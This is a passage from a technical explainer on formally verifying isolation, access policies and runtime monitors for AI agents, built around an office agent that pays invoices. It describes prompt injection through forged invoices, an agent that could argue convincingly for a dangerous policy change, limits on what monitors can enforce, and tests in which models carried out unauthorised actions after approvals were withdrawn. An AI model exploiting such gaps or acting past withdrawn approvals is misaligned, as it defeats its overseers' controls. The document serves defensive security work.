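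The engineers then rebuilt the software in separate parts. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 isolated the critical components from a virtual machine running unverified software, namely Linux and the camera software. The flight controls were on another computer. The red team received full control of the virtual machine from the start, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. They could disrupt the software inside it, but they could not break out or reach the flight controls. On the quadcopter, they had six weeks and all the source code, and found no way in. In 2017 the helicopter came under attack during a flight with a safety pilot on board. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely. Heiser adds that DARPA invited participants at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021 to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

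Anderson's objection to tiger teams, that the attackers may have missed something, still applies. But these trials are better evidence than an ordinary failed attack, because a theorem had already ruled out many routes and the trials tested its assumptions about the hardware, the configuration and the unverified code. The attackers also started with control of the untrusted part, which is the situation that matters for agents.

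But isolation was easier on the aircraft than in the office. A camera can do its job without sending commands to the flight controls, so the engineers could leave out that channel. The office agent has to send commands to the payment check because paying suppliers is part of its work.

### Verified isolation in the cloud

Many companies run their agents on rented computers in a data centre, where a hypervisor, a kernel-like program for virtual machines, separates one customer from another. AWS has verified part of its hypervisor. Saidi announces in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that this verified part is available on all rented machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. It sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor, which can now reach a customer's memory only through a small set of operations.

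The team's technical announcement, Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, gives the theorems more precisely. The team wrote the component in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and verified it in Isabelle, with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. They proved that:

- each operation does what its specification requires, finishes, and causes no memory or runtime errors;
- operations that modify one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unaffected (integrity);
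- outsiders can't distinguish between different private states of a virtual machine, except through information that it is explicitly allowed to release (confidentiality).

Mulligan says the correctness proof covers all operations. Saidi, more cautiously, says the verification covers only the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that AWS will extend it to other components that affect security. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, whereas seL4's machine-code proof removes the need to trust the compiler on some processors. When Saidi wrote, AWS was still planning to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, so outsiders had to rely on the company's claims about the theorems.

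Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Mulligan names three earlier verified systems, seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations, so Nitro's use in a large commercial service is new more than the idea is. The start-up Neutrality is building another such platform, Atoll, on seL4. The seL4 Foundation describes Atoll as providing a mathematical proof of isolation between customers, but says it is still under construction.

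Verified isolation in the cloud stops another customer's virtual machine from reading the company's invoices or changing its payment policy. If the agent and the payment check share one virtual machine, though, the AWS theorems don't cover separation between them. If the company put them in two virtual machines, the theorems would cover the protection of the payment check's memory from the agent. They would not rule out the agent bypassing the check and reaching the bank over the network.

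### The office agent in a virtual machine

Suppose the company runs its agent on seL4 with a 64-bit Arm processor, and divides the system into four parts besides the network driver:

- A virtual machine contains Linux, the harness and everything the agent's shell commands can use.
- The payment check contains the policy and the banking credentials. It is the only part with a channel to the bank.
- The mail service fetches and sends messages.
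- The gateway passes text to the company that runs the language model and returns the answers.

The virtual machine has channels to the other three parts but none to the network driver. Suppose the forged invoice leads the agent to run the worst possible shell command, and the attacker gains complete control of Linux. If the capabilities match the design and the assumptions hold, the theorems still guarantee that the attacker can't change the payment check or its policy, can't read the banking credentials from the check's memory (at least through the channels in the model), and can't send anything out of the virtual machine except as a request to one of the three services. This is a strong form of the mediation premise because it holds for every program the attacker might write.

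The theorems don't protect the files inside the virtual machine, so the attacker can delete all the invoices stored there. They also don't show that the three services work correctly. If the payment check still had the faulty 32-bit sum, seL4 would protect the program without correcting the error. A keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) makes the general point that a system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

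Network cards usually access memory directly, and none of seL4's verified configurations covers the hardware that restricts such access. The network driver and this hardware therefore remain in the trusted computing base. However, the driver can be small. On LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, one network driver has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for its Linux counterpart. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines. Heiser reports that early experiments suggest automated tools can verify such components one at a time, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. A payment check could be about the same size.

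The kernel also does not control other computers. A thief who has the company's banking password can log in from his own computer. The gateway sends much of what the agent reads to the model's provider, whose machines the proof does not cover.

Even if every component is verified, the agent can still do harm through the channels it has. It can send a customer list to a stranger in an ordinary email, or ask the payment check to send $980 to the forger's account. The kernel delivers both requests, as its specification requires. It could prevent them only by removing the channels, and then the agent couldn't answer mail or pay anyone.

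## Permissions: what can be proved about an access policy

The payment check has a channel to the bank, and a policy decides which payments may go through it. One kind of proof covers the engine, the program that reads the policy and answers each request. It shows that every answer agrees with the definition of the policy language, which supports the correctness premise whether the policy is good or bad. Another kind covers a particular policy and shows that it never allows something its author meant to forbid. This supports the policy premise, and somebody has to repeat the proof whenever the policy changes. A company can have either proof without the other, so an engine that has been proved correct will still approve a payment to a forger if the policy allows payments to anyone.

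### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed by AWS. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action affects), and it can carry further details called the context. When the office agent pays an invoice, the resource could be the bank account that receives the money. The company might write these two policies, with amounts in cents:

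```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in Group::"suppliers"
) when { context.amount <= 100000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
) when { resource.changedThisWeek };
```

The permit policy allows payments of up to $1,000 to accounts in the suppliers group. The forbid policy blocks payments to any account that the bookkeeper entered or changed in the past week. Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, in whatever order the policies appear. Three payments show how this works:

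- The genuine $640 for Hallam Paper satisfies the permit policy and not the forbid policy, so Cedar allows it.
- The forged $980 goes to an account outside the suppliers group. It satisfies neither policy, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. This is called default deny.
- A fraudster persuades the bookkeeper by phone to add his account to the group, and then sends an invoice. The payment satisfies both policies. Forbid overrides permit, so Cedar denies it, at least for the first week.

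A Cedar policy can fail to produce an answer, for example because a sum is too large to store. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) formally defines a request as satisfying a policy only if the policy evaluates to true, so a policy that ends in an error has no effect. This is safe for a permit policy, but an error in a prohibition can let through a request it was meant to block. Suppose the company permits all payments to suppliers but prohibits payment of invoices where net amount plus tax exceeds $1,000. If an invoice's amounts are near the largest number Cedar can store, the sum overflows, the prohibition has no effect, and Cedar allows the payment. A bank would refuse a payment that large, but other conditions that use arithmetic may have no such safeguard. The engine has followed its definition exactly, so a proof about the engine can't reveal the mistake.

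### A proved model and a tested program

AWS writes the core of Cedar twice, once as a short model in Lean and once as a production program in Rust. In the model, a function called `isAuthorized` collects the permit and forbid policies that a request satisfies and applies the decision rule. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* gives one of the theorems about it:

> if the request satisfies some forbid policy in the collection, isAuthorized returns deny

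The theorem holds for every collection of policies, every request and all data about users and resources. Its proof takes a few steps, because the result follows almost directly from the function's definition. Most of the work went into the validator, which checks new policies against a schema (a description of the kinds of data that exist) before anyone uses them. AWS proved that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating the policy never causes a type error, such as comparing an amount with a name. This proof has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days. A policy with the faulty prohibition can still pass the validator, because an overflow is not a type error.

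In early 2024 the Lean model had 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the Rust code 24,915, including tests and code for error messages. The theorems apply only to the model. AWS uses differential random testing to check that the Rust program behaves the same way. Every night a program generates millions of random inputs, runs the model and the Rust program on each, and checks whether their results differ. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar until its model, proofs and tests are up to date.

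Random tests can find faults that realistic data would miss, such as the 32-bit overflow in the first payment rule. If a tester drew both amounts evenly from all non-negative 32-bit values, the sum would overflow for about half of the pairs, and the fault would show up almost at once. Faults that depend on a few particular values are harder to find. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of all inputs, the probability that *m* independent random tests all miss it is

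> (1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

If a fault affects one input in a million, a million tests will miss it about 37% of the time, but ten million will almost always find it. Much rarer faults could go undetected through years of nightly tests, so Cedar's guarantee is weaker than that of seL4, whose proofs cover the C code.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports four bugs found in Cedar's validator during work on proofs, and 21 more found in various parts of Cedar through random testing. The random tests also covered parts of Cedar that have no Lean model, so the counts don't show that testing is the better method.

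### Cedar between the agent and its tools

AWS uses Cedar to control agents in AgentCore, its service for running them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between an agent and its remote tools. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks everything that the policy does not allow. For the office agent it would work roughly like this:

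1. The agent asks which tools exist. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would deny whatever the arguments, so the model never learns of it.
2. The model produces a tool call, such as a payment of $640, and the harness sends it to the gateway.
3. The gateway puts together a Cedar request. The user's identity comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the amount and the payee come from the model's tool call.
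4. Cedar evaluates the request, and the gateway either passes the call on to the tool or refuses it.

The two origins in step 3 affect how a company should write its rules. A prompt injection can change the amount in the tool call, but the policy still limits it to $1,000. If the tool call also had a field for whether the manager had approved the invoice, the injection could make the model fill in "yes", so a rule that relied on this field would give no protection. The approval has to come from the company's own records.

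AWS says that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so the company still needs isolation to stop shell commands from bypassing it.

### Asking a solver about a policy

Suppose that the policy has been in use for a year and an administrator, or an AI agent working for her, rewrites it. Let *a* be the amount in dollars and *s* the statement that the payee is on the supplier list. The rewriting introduces a mistake of one word:

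> old rule: a ≤ 1,000 and s
>
> new rule: a ≤ 1,000 or s

The administrator can ask an SMT solver whether any request satisfies the new rule and not the old one:

> (a ≤ 1,000 or s) and not (a ≤ 1,000 and s)

The solver first treats "a ≤ 1,000" and "s" as two unknowns that are each true or false. It searches for a combination that makes the whole formula true, and finds that the first can be false and the second true. A separate arithmetic procedure then searches for an amount that fits, here any amount above 1,000. The solver returns an example, such as a payment of $50,000 to a listed supplier. If no amount had fitted, the solver would have ruled out that combination and tried others until it found an example or ran out of combinations.

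The solver returns one example of what has changed, and there may be others. The formula is also true when the amount is small and the payee is not on the list, as with the forger's $980. An administrator who saw only the $50,000 payment might add a $1,000 cap for listed suppliers and think the problem was solved. She needs to run the query again, and this time the solver returns a small payment to an unlisted payee. She notices that "or" should have been "and". After she restores the old wording, the solver reports that no such request exists.

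She can also ask whether any request satisfies the old rule but not the faulty new one. None does, so the new rule allows everything the old one did, and more. AWS's analysis tool for Cedar compares two sets of policies in both directions and reports the result for each action. In one AWS example, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, although the extra condition may look stricter, and an order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount.

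These comparisons use the old policy as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one, but they miss any mistake carried over from the old policy. To check a policy against what its author wanted, somebody has to state a boundary, such as "no payment to an account outside the suppliers group". The solver can then look for a request that the policy allows but the boundary forbids.

AgentCore also runs checks that need no stated boundary. It detects permit policies that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to belong to two different tiers at once, and permit policies that always apply, such as one that requires an order to contain either at least 100 units or fewer than 100. It also reports when a forbid policy completely cancels a permit policy. When AgentCore finds such errors, it does not attach the policies to the gateway and shows the author the reason. It runs similar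 checks on policies that a language model has drafted from plain language. These patterns are nearly always mistakes, whatever the owner intended. But the checks would miss a limit of $10,000 that should have been $1,000, because it fits none of these patterns.

### Verifying the translation

A solver works on logical formulas, so another program first has to translate the Cedar policies. If the translator drops a condition or handles errors wrongly, the solver may correctly report that no bad request satisfies the formula, while the actual policy allows one. SymCert, the framework that Torlak built at AWS, is a translator with a machine-checked proof in Lean. One analysis built on it asks whether a set of policies denies every request. Torlak proves two theorems about this analysis, both on the assumption that the solver is correct:

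- Soundness: if the analysis reports that the policies deny everything, Cedar denies every well-formed request.
- Completeness: if the analysis reports a counterexample, it is a well-formed request that Cedar really allows.

A well-formed request comes with data on every user, resource and group that it or the policies mention, and no group in the data may contain itself.

Both theorems depend on the translation having the same meaning as the policy. Take the condition "amount ≤ 1,000". With the amount unknown, SymCert translates it into the formula *a* ≤ 1,000, and setting *a* to 640 makes the formula true. Setting the amount to 640 before the translation also gives true, and so does running the condition in Cedar. Torlak proves that these results always agree:

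> translate, then fill in the values = fill in the values, then translate = what Cedar computes

She had first tried to write a single Dafny proof that the translation matches Cedar. It took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of the language and was hard to maintain. After she split the claim into the two equalities above, the final step took four lines of Lean, though the lemmas behind it are much longer. The proofs for the whole framework have 21,747 lines and took 505 hours of work.

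Completeness was also difficult because a solver's answer assigns groups to each of the infinitely many accounts that could exist, and some of these assignments may be nonsense, such as a group that contains itself. A formula that rules this out for every possible account or group can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown". SymCert therefore imposes the condition only on the accounts and groups that the policies can refer to. It then repairs the solver's answer by removing all other accounts and groups from their groups, and Torlak proves that this repair never changes the result of a policy.

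Once the framework existed, writing and verifying five analyses that AWS uses, including a comparison of two policy sets, took one working day. On eight example applications, typical queries took less than 40 milliseconds, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three. AWS's older analyser for cloud permissions, Zelkova, runs a billion times a day. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it may report problems that don't exist.

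The solver remains in the trusted computing base. AWS runs a Rust version of SymCert in production and tests it against the Lean version every day, but has not proved it correct. So for both the analyses and the engine, AWS relies on random testing to check that the program customers use matches the Lean version covered by the proofs.

### Google's verifier for CEL

Google has a similar tool for its Common Expression Language (CEL), in which developers write conditions for other software to check. One common use is in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, where CEL conditions can determine which programs it accepts. Google's *Securing the agentic era* announced the verifier in August 2026. Google built it because AI agents now write and rewrite policies, and an agent may produce a policy that passes all existing tests but fails on other inputs.

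In one of the examples, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low or a high network port (a number that identifies a service on a computer). She writes this condition and asks the verifier whether it is always true:

> port > 1024 or port ≤ 80

The verifier passes the question to Z3 and returns port 81 as a counterexample. The condition leaves out all 944 ports from 81 to 1024. A developer who tested ports 80, 443 and 8080 would have caught the mistake through port 443, but one who tested only 80 and 8080 would have missed it.

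Another example resembles the faulty supplier rule. A policy allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production, the live system that customers use. An agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the shortened rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier finds a request that the two versions treat differently.

Some policies call functions written by their own developers, which the verifier may not be able to interpret. If the company's policy used a function `isTrustedSupplier`, a solver could assume the function returns any answer and raise a false alarm. Google's verifier instead marks such a possible problem as "Inconclusive", and Google guarantees that every violation the verifier reports is real. By design, an "Inconclusive" result does not stop the automated process that tests new code. A company that relies on the verifier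 should therefore have someone read the policy when this result appears, because the policy may still contain a violation.

The announcement does not mention a machine-checked proof, like Torlak's for Cedar, that the translation from CEL to formulas is correct. A developer can check a reported counterexample by running it, but a report that none exists is harder to check, so the developer has to trust Google's translator as well as Z3.

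### Why policy languages are weak

Cedar has no loops, and its policies can't store anything between requests. CEL is also limited by design. Its documentation, CEL (2026), describes it as non-Turing complete, so it can't express every possible computation. These limits keep decisions fast and make policies easier to analyze with the solver.

If a policy could be any program, no general method could answer every question about it. For example, a policy could run some program P and then allow a payment. This policy allows payments only if P eventually stops, so a tool that could always tell whether a policy ever allows a payment could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The rules in Balunović and colleagues' analyser have this problem because they may contain any Python function. The analyser can apply a rule to one trace, but no tool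 can answer every question about what such rules allow in general.

A weak language for conditions is not always enough, because people and programs also change who has which rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a general model of such changes. The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. One command might be "if X owns file F, give Y the right to read F." They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every starting table and every set of commands, whether some sequence of those commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not have it before.

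The proof shows that the table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each position on the tape becomes a user. That user's rights over itself record the symbol at that position and, if the machine is there, the machine's state. Each user also has a right over the next one, which keeps the positions in order. Each step becomes a command that changes a few rights, and the table gets a new user whenever the machine needs more tape. One chosen right appears only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could predict the spread of this right would solve Turing's problem.

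The undecidability result applies to the general case, but not to many restricted systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. A solver query about a fixed Cedar policy also avoids the problem, since it covers a single decision, during which no rights change. At the office, however, rights can change between decisions, because the bookkeeper adds suppliers, administrators edit policies, and some agents can now ask for more access while they work.

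### Agents that ask for more access

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, which restrict their access to files, networks and credentials. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let the agent read from a service but block it from making changes there. It also keeps the real passwords and keys from the agent and inserts them only after a request passes the checks.

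If the supervisor denies a request, the agent can propose a policy change. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the procedure, which is off by default. The agent drafts a narrow network rule and gives its reasons. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it, and an approved rule takes effect while the agent is still running. NVIDIA tells developers that they are approving the rule and that the agent's reasons are only background. This matters because an agent under an attacker's influence could give convincing reasons for a dangerous rule.

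OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay within boundaries the operator has set. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method for OpenShell, including Z3 and containment queries. A containment query checks whether one policy allows only what another allows. It has the same form as the query about the supplier rule, with the operator's boundary in place of the old rule.

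A check of this kind offers a way around the 1976 result. If the first policy lies within the boundary, and no new policy takes effect until the prover has shown that it does too, then every policy in force will lie within the boundary, however many changes the agent proposes. Nobody has to predict how rights will spread, because the system refuses any change that would extend them beyond the boundary. The guarantee covers only the permissions in the prover's model, and it depends on the operator having set the boundary correctly.

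Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test of policy changes in which challenger agents tried to obtain permission to write to a protected GitHub repository. Over ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions, or about one every 78 seconds, a pace at which few people could review carefully. The reviewer mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no agent wrote to the repository.

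Biometric Update does not identify which part of OpenShell rejected the policy. It may have been the prover, but the proposal was malformed, so an ordinary format check could have been enough. The trial is therefore evidence for placing a separate check behind the reviewer, not for the prover in particular. The reviewer's error rate of one in 416, or about 0.24%, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the proposals were dangerous.

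### Ten payments of $900

Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request, which AWS presents as an advantage because it makes decisions predictable. It also means that Cedar alone can't enforce the company's limit of $5,000 a week. If Cedar allows a $900 payment to an approved supplier, it will allow the same request nine more times, for a total of $9,000.

Rewording the rule cannot prevent this as long as each decision depends only on the current request and on data that earlier payments do not change. Any such rule that allows a payment once also allows it ten times. Lowering the limit to $100 per payment would only force the attacker to send more requests. The solver queries in this section also miss the problem, because each looks for a single bad request, and each of the ten payments is acceptable by itself. To enforce the weekly limit, either a program must record each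 payment and give Cedar the running total with the next request, or the rule itself must keep track of earlier payments.

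## Rules about sequences of actions

To stop the run of $900 payments, the $5,000 weekly limit needs a memory. The simplest version stores one number, *t*, the total that has gone out this week, which starts at zero. When the agent asks to pay *a* dollars, the payment check applies this rule:

> if t + a ≤ 5,000, pay and replace t with t + a
>
> otherwise, refuse and leave t unchanged

The first five payments bring *t* to $4,500. The sixth would bring it to $5,400, so the check rejects it and rejects the remaining four for the same reason. A request for $400 would still go through.

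In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider calls a rule of this form a security automaton. Each action either moves the automaton to a new state or has no permitted move from the current one, in which case the monitor intervenes. One of his examples has two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after, and lets the program send messages only in the first. Balunović and colleagues' rule against shell commands after reading mail works the same way.

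If *t* resets to zero every Monday, an attacker can take $5,000 late on Sunday and another $5,000 just after midnight. To limit the total over any seven-day period, the check has to store the time and amount of each payment from the previous seven days.

### Safety and liveness

A run is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes, which may never end. Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a run and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can use only the past actions and the one now requested, not the agent's later actions or what the agent would have done with different mail. It therefore has to judge each run by itself. It can't allow a violation that a later action might repair, because the run may end before then. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

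Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. A run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider's theorem is that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Letting the agent continue after a refusal, as the payment check does, doesn't enlarge the class of rules the monitor can enforce.

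The rule "never pay more than $5,000 a week" is a safety property because a violation happens at a particular payment and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. Access rules that depend on a program's earlier actions are also safety properties (Basin et al., 2012).

A monitor can't enforce the rule "every invoice is eventually answered" because no finite run breaks it. However long an invoice has waited, the reply may still come. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can still go on to satisfy it. In Schneider's example from online trade, a monitor can prevent a seller who has received payment from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't ensure delivery, because the seller may stop acting altogether.

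With a three-day deadline, the rule about invoices becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone. A monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Enforceable rules are therefore a narrower class than safety properties. If the deadline were 100 of the agent's own actions, a monitor could enforce it by stopping the agent before action 101, even if the invoice was still unanswered.

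There is a different reason why a monitor cannot enforce noninterference, the rule that the public output does not depend on the secret. Suppose the agent opens the payroll file and then emails a supplier that the company will pay on Thursday. Whether this reveals anything about the payroll depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, but the monitor observes only the run that took place. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no mail to outsiders after the agent has opened the payroll file. This prevents leaks by mail, but it also blocks the harmless message about Thursday.

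Schneider's result also means that extra refusals never break an enforceable rule. A company can therefore run several monitors one after another and all their rules will hold. But a layer that refuses everything also satisfies every such rule, so a proof of safety is no evidence that the agent is still useful.

Monitors that can hold back or insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the company's ledger. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to require the entry first, so it would halt an agent that pays first and does the bookkeeping afterwards. A more powerful monitor can hold the payment order until the agent writes the entry, then release both, or it can write the entry itself. This works only if the monitor can supply the missing action. It can fill in a ledger line, but it can't write a sensible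 reply to a disputed invoice. An automatic acknowledgement might satisfy the wording of the rule without giving the supplier any information.

### Proof over every run

There are infinitely many possible runs, so nobody can check them one at a time. Proof by induction covers them all in two steps. For the weekly limit, the claim to prove is that *t* never exceeds 5,000.

1. At the start, *t* is 0, so the claim holds.
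2. Suppose that it holds after some number of requests and the agent makes another. If the check refuses, *t* stays the same. If the check pays, it has just established that *t* + *a* ≤ 5,000, and *t* + *a* is the new total.

The claim therefore holds after any number of requests. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent requests a payment, so the claim also holds for an agent that has read the forged invoice.

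*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a general version of this in Lean. In the paper's example, an agent tests a client's website for weaknesses. A contract specifies which sites the agent may contact, which types of request it may send and where it may report its findings, and limits it to 10,000 requests. The theorem states that for any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract.

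The company needs to prove that *t* equals the money paid this week and is at most 5,000. It is easy to prove only the limit on *t*, which is not enough. Suppose the payment check accepts negative amounts, perhaps to allow for credit notes. A request for −$4,000 lowers *t*, and the two steps above remain valid because *t* stays below 5,000. But if the bank rejects the negative order, *t* no longer matches the money that has left the account, and the attacker can take another $4,000. David and colleagues prevent this by measuring costs in whole numbers that can't be negative. A midweek restart that reset *t* to zero would also make it differ from the money paid, so the proof has to include restarts among the possible events.

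The proof covers a running total over a whole assignment. The part checked in Lean does not include liveness properties or limits over a moving time window, such as any seven-day period. The paper also assumes that the monitor sees each action before it happens and receives a correct description of it. The paper presents a formal model but no implementation of the monitor.

### Checking a program before it starts

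If the agent commits to a complete plan, as in Meijer's design, a verifier can examine every path through it in advance. Schneider notes that a program with such a proof needs no monitor for the rule in question. The verifier also has information that a monitor lacks, because it can see what the program will do next. Take this plan:

```
for invoice in friday_invoices:
    pay_if_within_limit(invoice)
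    reply(invoice)
```

The list is finite and each pass through the loop reaches `reply`, so a verifier can prove that every invoice gets an answer, provided the tools work and each call returns. No monitor of Schneider's kind could guarantee this. In 2000 he left open how much more methods like this verifier can enforce. But many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to verify.

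Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify the guard in advance instead of the plan. Their system, built at Google, works as follows:

1. A user states a security rule in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and writes formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
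3. It generates tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a set number of attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a set limit.
5. While the agent works, another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and the function decides on each action.

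The conditions in step 4 form a contract like those in Dafny. A payment rule's contract might assume that the amount is a non-negative whole number of cents, and guarantee that the answer is "allow" only if the payee is an approved supplier and the amount is at most $1,000.

In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. With VeriGuard, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under attack, slightly more than the 61.7% it completed with neither attacks nor a defence. A language model that judged each action without any verified code also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The tests therefore support the design as a whole, but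 they can't show what the proof contributed. A proof might still matter against attackers who look for rare faults in the function that a fixed set of attacks may never reach.

The system's response to a violation also mattered. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed nothing. Warning the agent and asking for a new plan let 11.9% of attacks through. Blocking the suspicious tool call and asking for a new plan gave the best results.

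Language models still do the work before and after the proof. One writes the conditions, which Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check by hand. Another reads the agent's text, which may include text from an attacker, and fills in the function's inputs. If it gives the payee as Hallam Paper when the tool call names the forger's account, the function will approve the payment to the forger even though it is working as verified. For structured tool calls, a company could avoid this by copying the account and amount directly from the call.

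### Approvals that lapse

A monitor's correct decision can become wrong before the action happens. Suppose the payment check looks up a supplier's approval at 10:00. At 10:01 the bookkeeper phones the supplier, learns that the invoice is forged, and withdraws the approval. At 10:02 the order still goes to the bank, because the check relied on the earlier approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which makes the decision at the moment an action takes effect. At that moment, exactly this action must have at least one complete justification. The approval must still be valid and the facts behind it current. Any steps it depends on must be complete, the target and content must match, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that produced the request.

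These parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves an invoice for $640. The supplier then corrects it to $940, and the bookkeeper approves the new version but later withdraws her approval. The manager's approval is still valid, and the bookkeeper's approval refers to the current version. A program that checks separately whether a valid approval exists and whether an approval matches the current version will find that both conditions hold and pay $940, although nobody now approves that payment.

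Such failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published and repaired security faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 faults come from OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

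Santos-Grueiro also gave five models tasks in which an owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact halfway through. When the models were not told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an unauthorised action, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. When they were told, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one task and Sonnet in none. In many of the tasks, the models had no way to learn of the change without being told, but in 14 of the 36 they could have found out with their tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14, and Sonnet in nine.

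The remedy is to check the justification and carry out the action in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. This is simple if approvals and payments are in the same database. If they belong to separate services, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a permit already issued, so the action can still go ahead for up to the permit's lifetime, plus a margin for differences between clocks. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, a process that took about 50 milliseconds ran less than a millisecond longer on average with his general-purpose checker than with a check written directly for the service. At the office, the bank is a separate service that the company can't modify, so the company's last chance to check is just before it sends the order.

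The single-use rule must also hold when many requests arrive at the same time. In each of 100 trials in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permit, and exactly one succeeded. These tests support the rule but do not prove that it always holds.

Santos-Grueiro does have a proof in Lean. In his model, every action that takes effect has a complete and current justification at that moment, provided that no action bypasses the check and each check is indivisible from its action. The model leaves out a good deal:

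- It doesn't show that the actual services, written in Python, behave like the model.
- It takes for granted that approval services are honest and that nobody can forge their signatures.
- It can't tell whether the policy lists every relevant fact.
- It doesn't cover crashes, changes of policy, or how long a service keeps its record of used permits.

If the company restores its database from yesterday's backup, it may lose the record that a permit was used this morning. In that case, the proof doesn't rule out a second payment on the same permit before it expires.

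### Rules that depend on a detector

The payment check has exact data for enforcing the weekly limit. A rule against sending personal data to strangers relies on a detector to recognise personal data, and detectors make mistakes. The usual solution is to treat a text as sensitive if the detector's estimated probability exceeds some threshold. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* that this can miss the combined risk of several texts. In their example, an agent tries to send out a summary of two messages, with estimated probabilities of 45% and 25% that they contain confidential information. With a threshold of 50%, neither message is treated as sensitive. But the probability that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

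Like a second model that reviews the first, a backup detector may make the same mistakes as the original. If two detectors each miss 2% of emails containing personal data, both miss 0.04% of those emails if their mistakes are independent, and 2% if their mistakes always coincide. If the correlation is unknown, 2% is the lowest safe estimate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, where the second run misses whatever the first run missed.

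The uncertainty grows with the number of emails. Suppose the agent sends 50 emails that contain personal data, and each has a 2% chance of getting past the detectors. The chance that at least one gets through is 2% if the failures always coincide, about 64% if they are independent, and 100% if exactly one of the 50 always gets through. Without any assumption about correlation, the only safe bound is the sum of the probabilities, 50 × 2% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the company had good evidence that the two detectors fail independently on each email, the chance per email would be 0.04% and the sum would be 2%.

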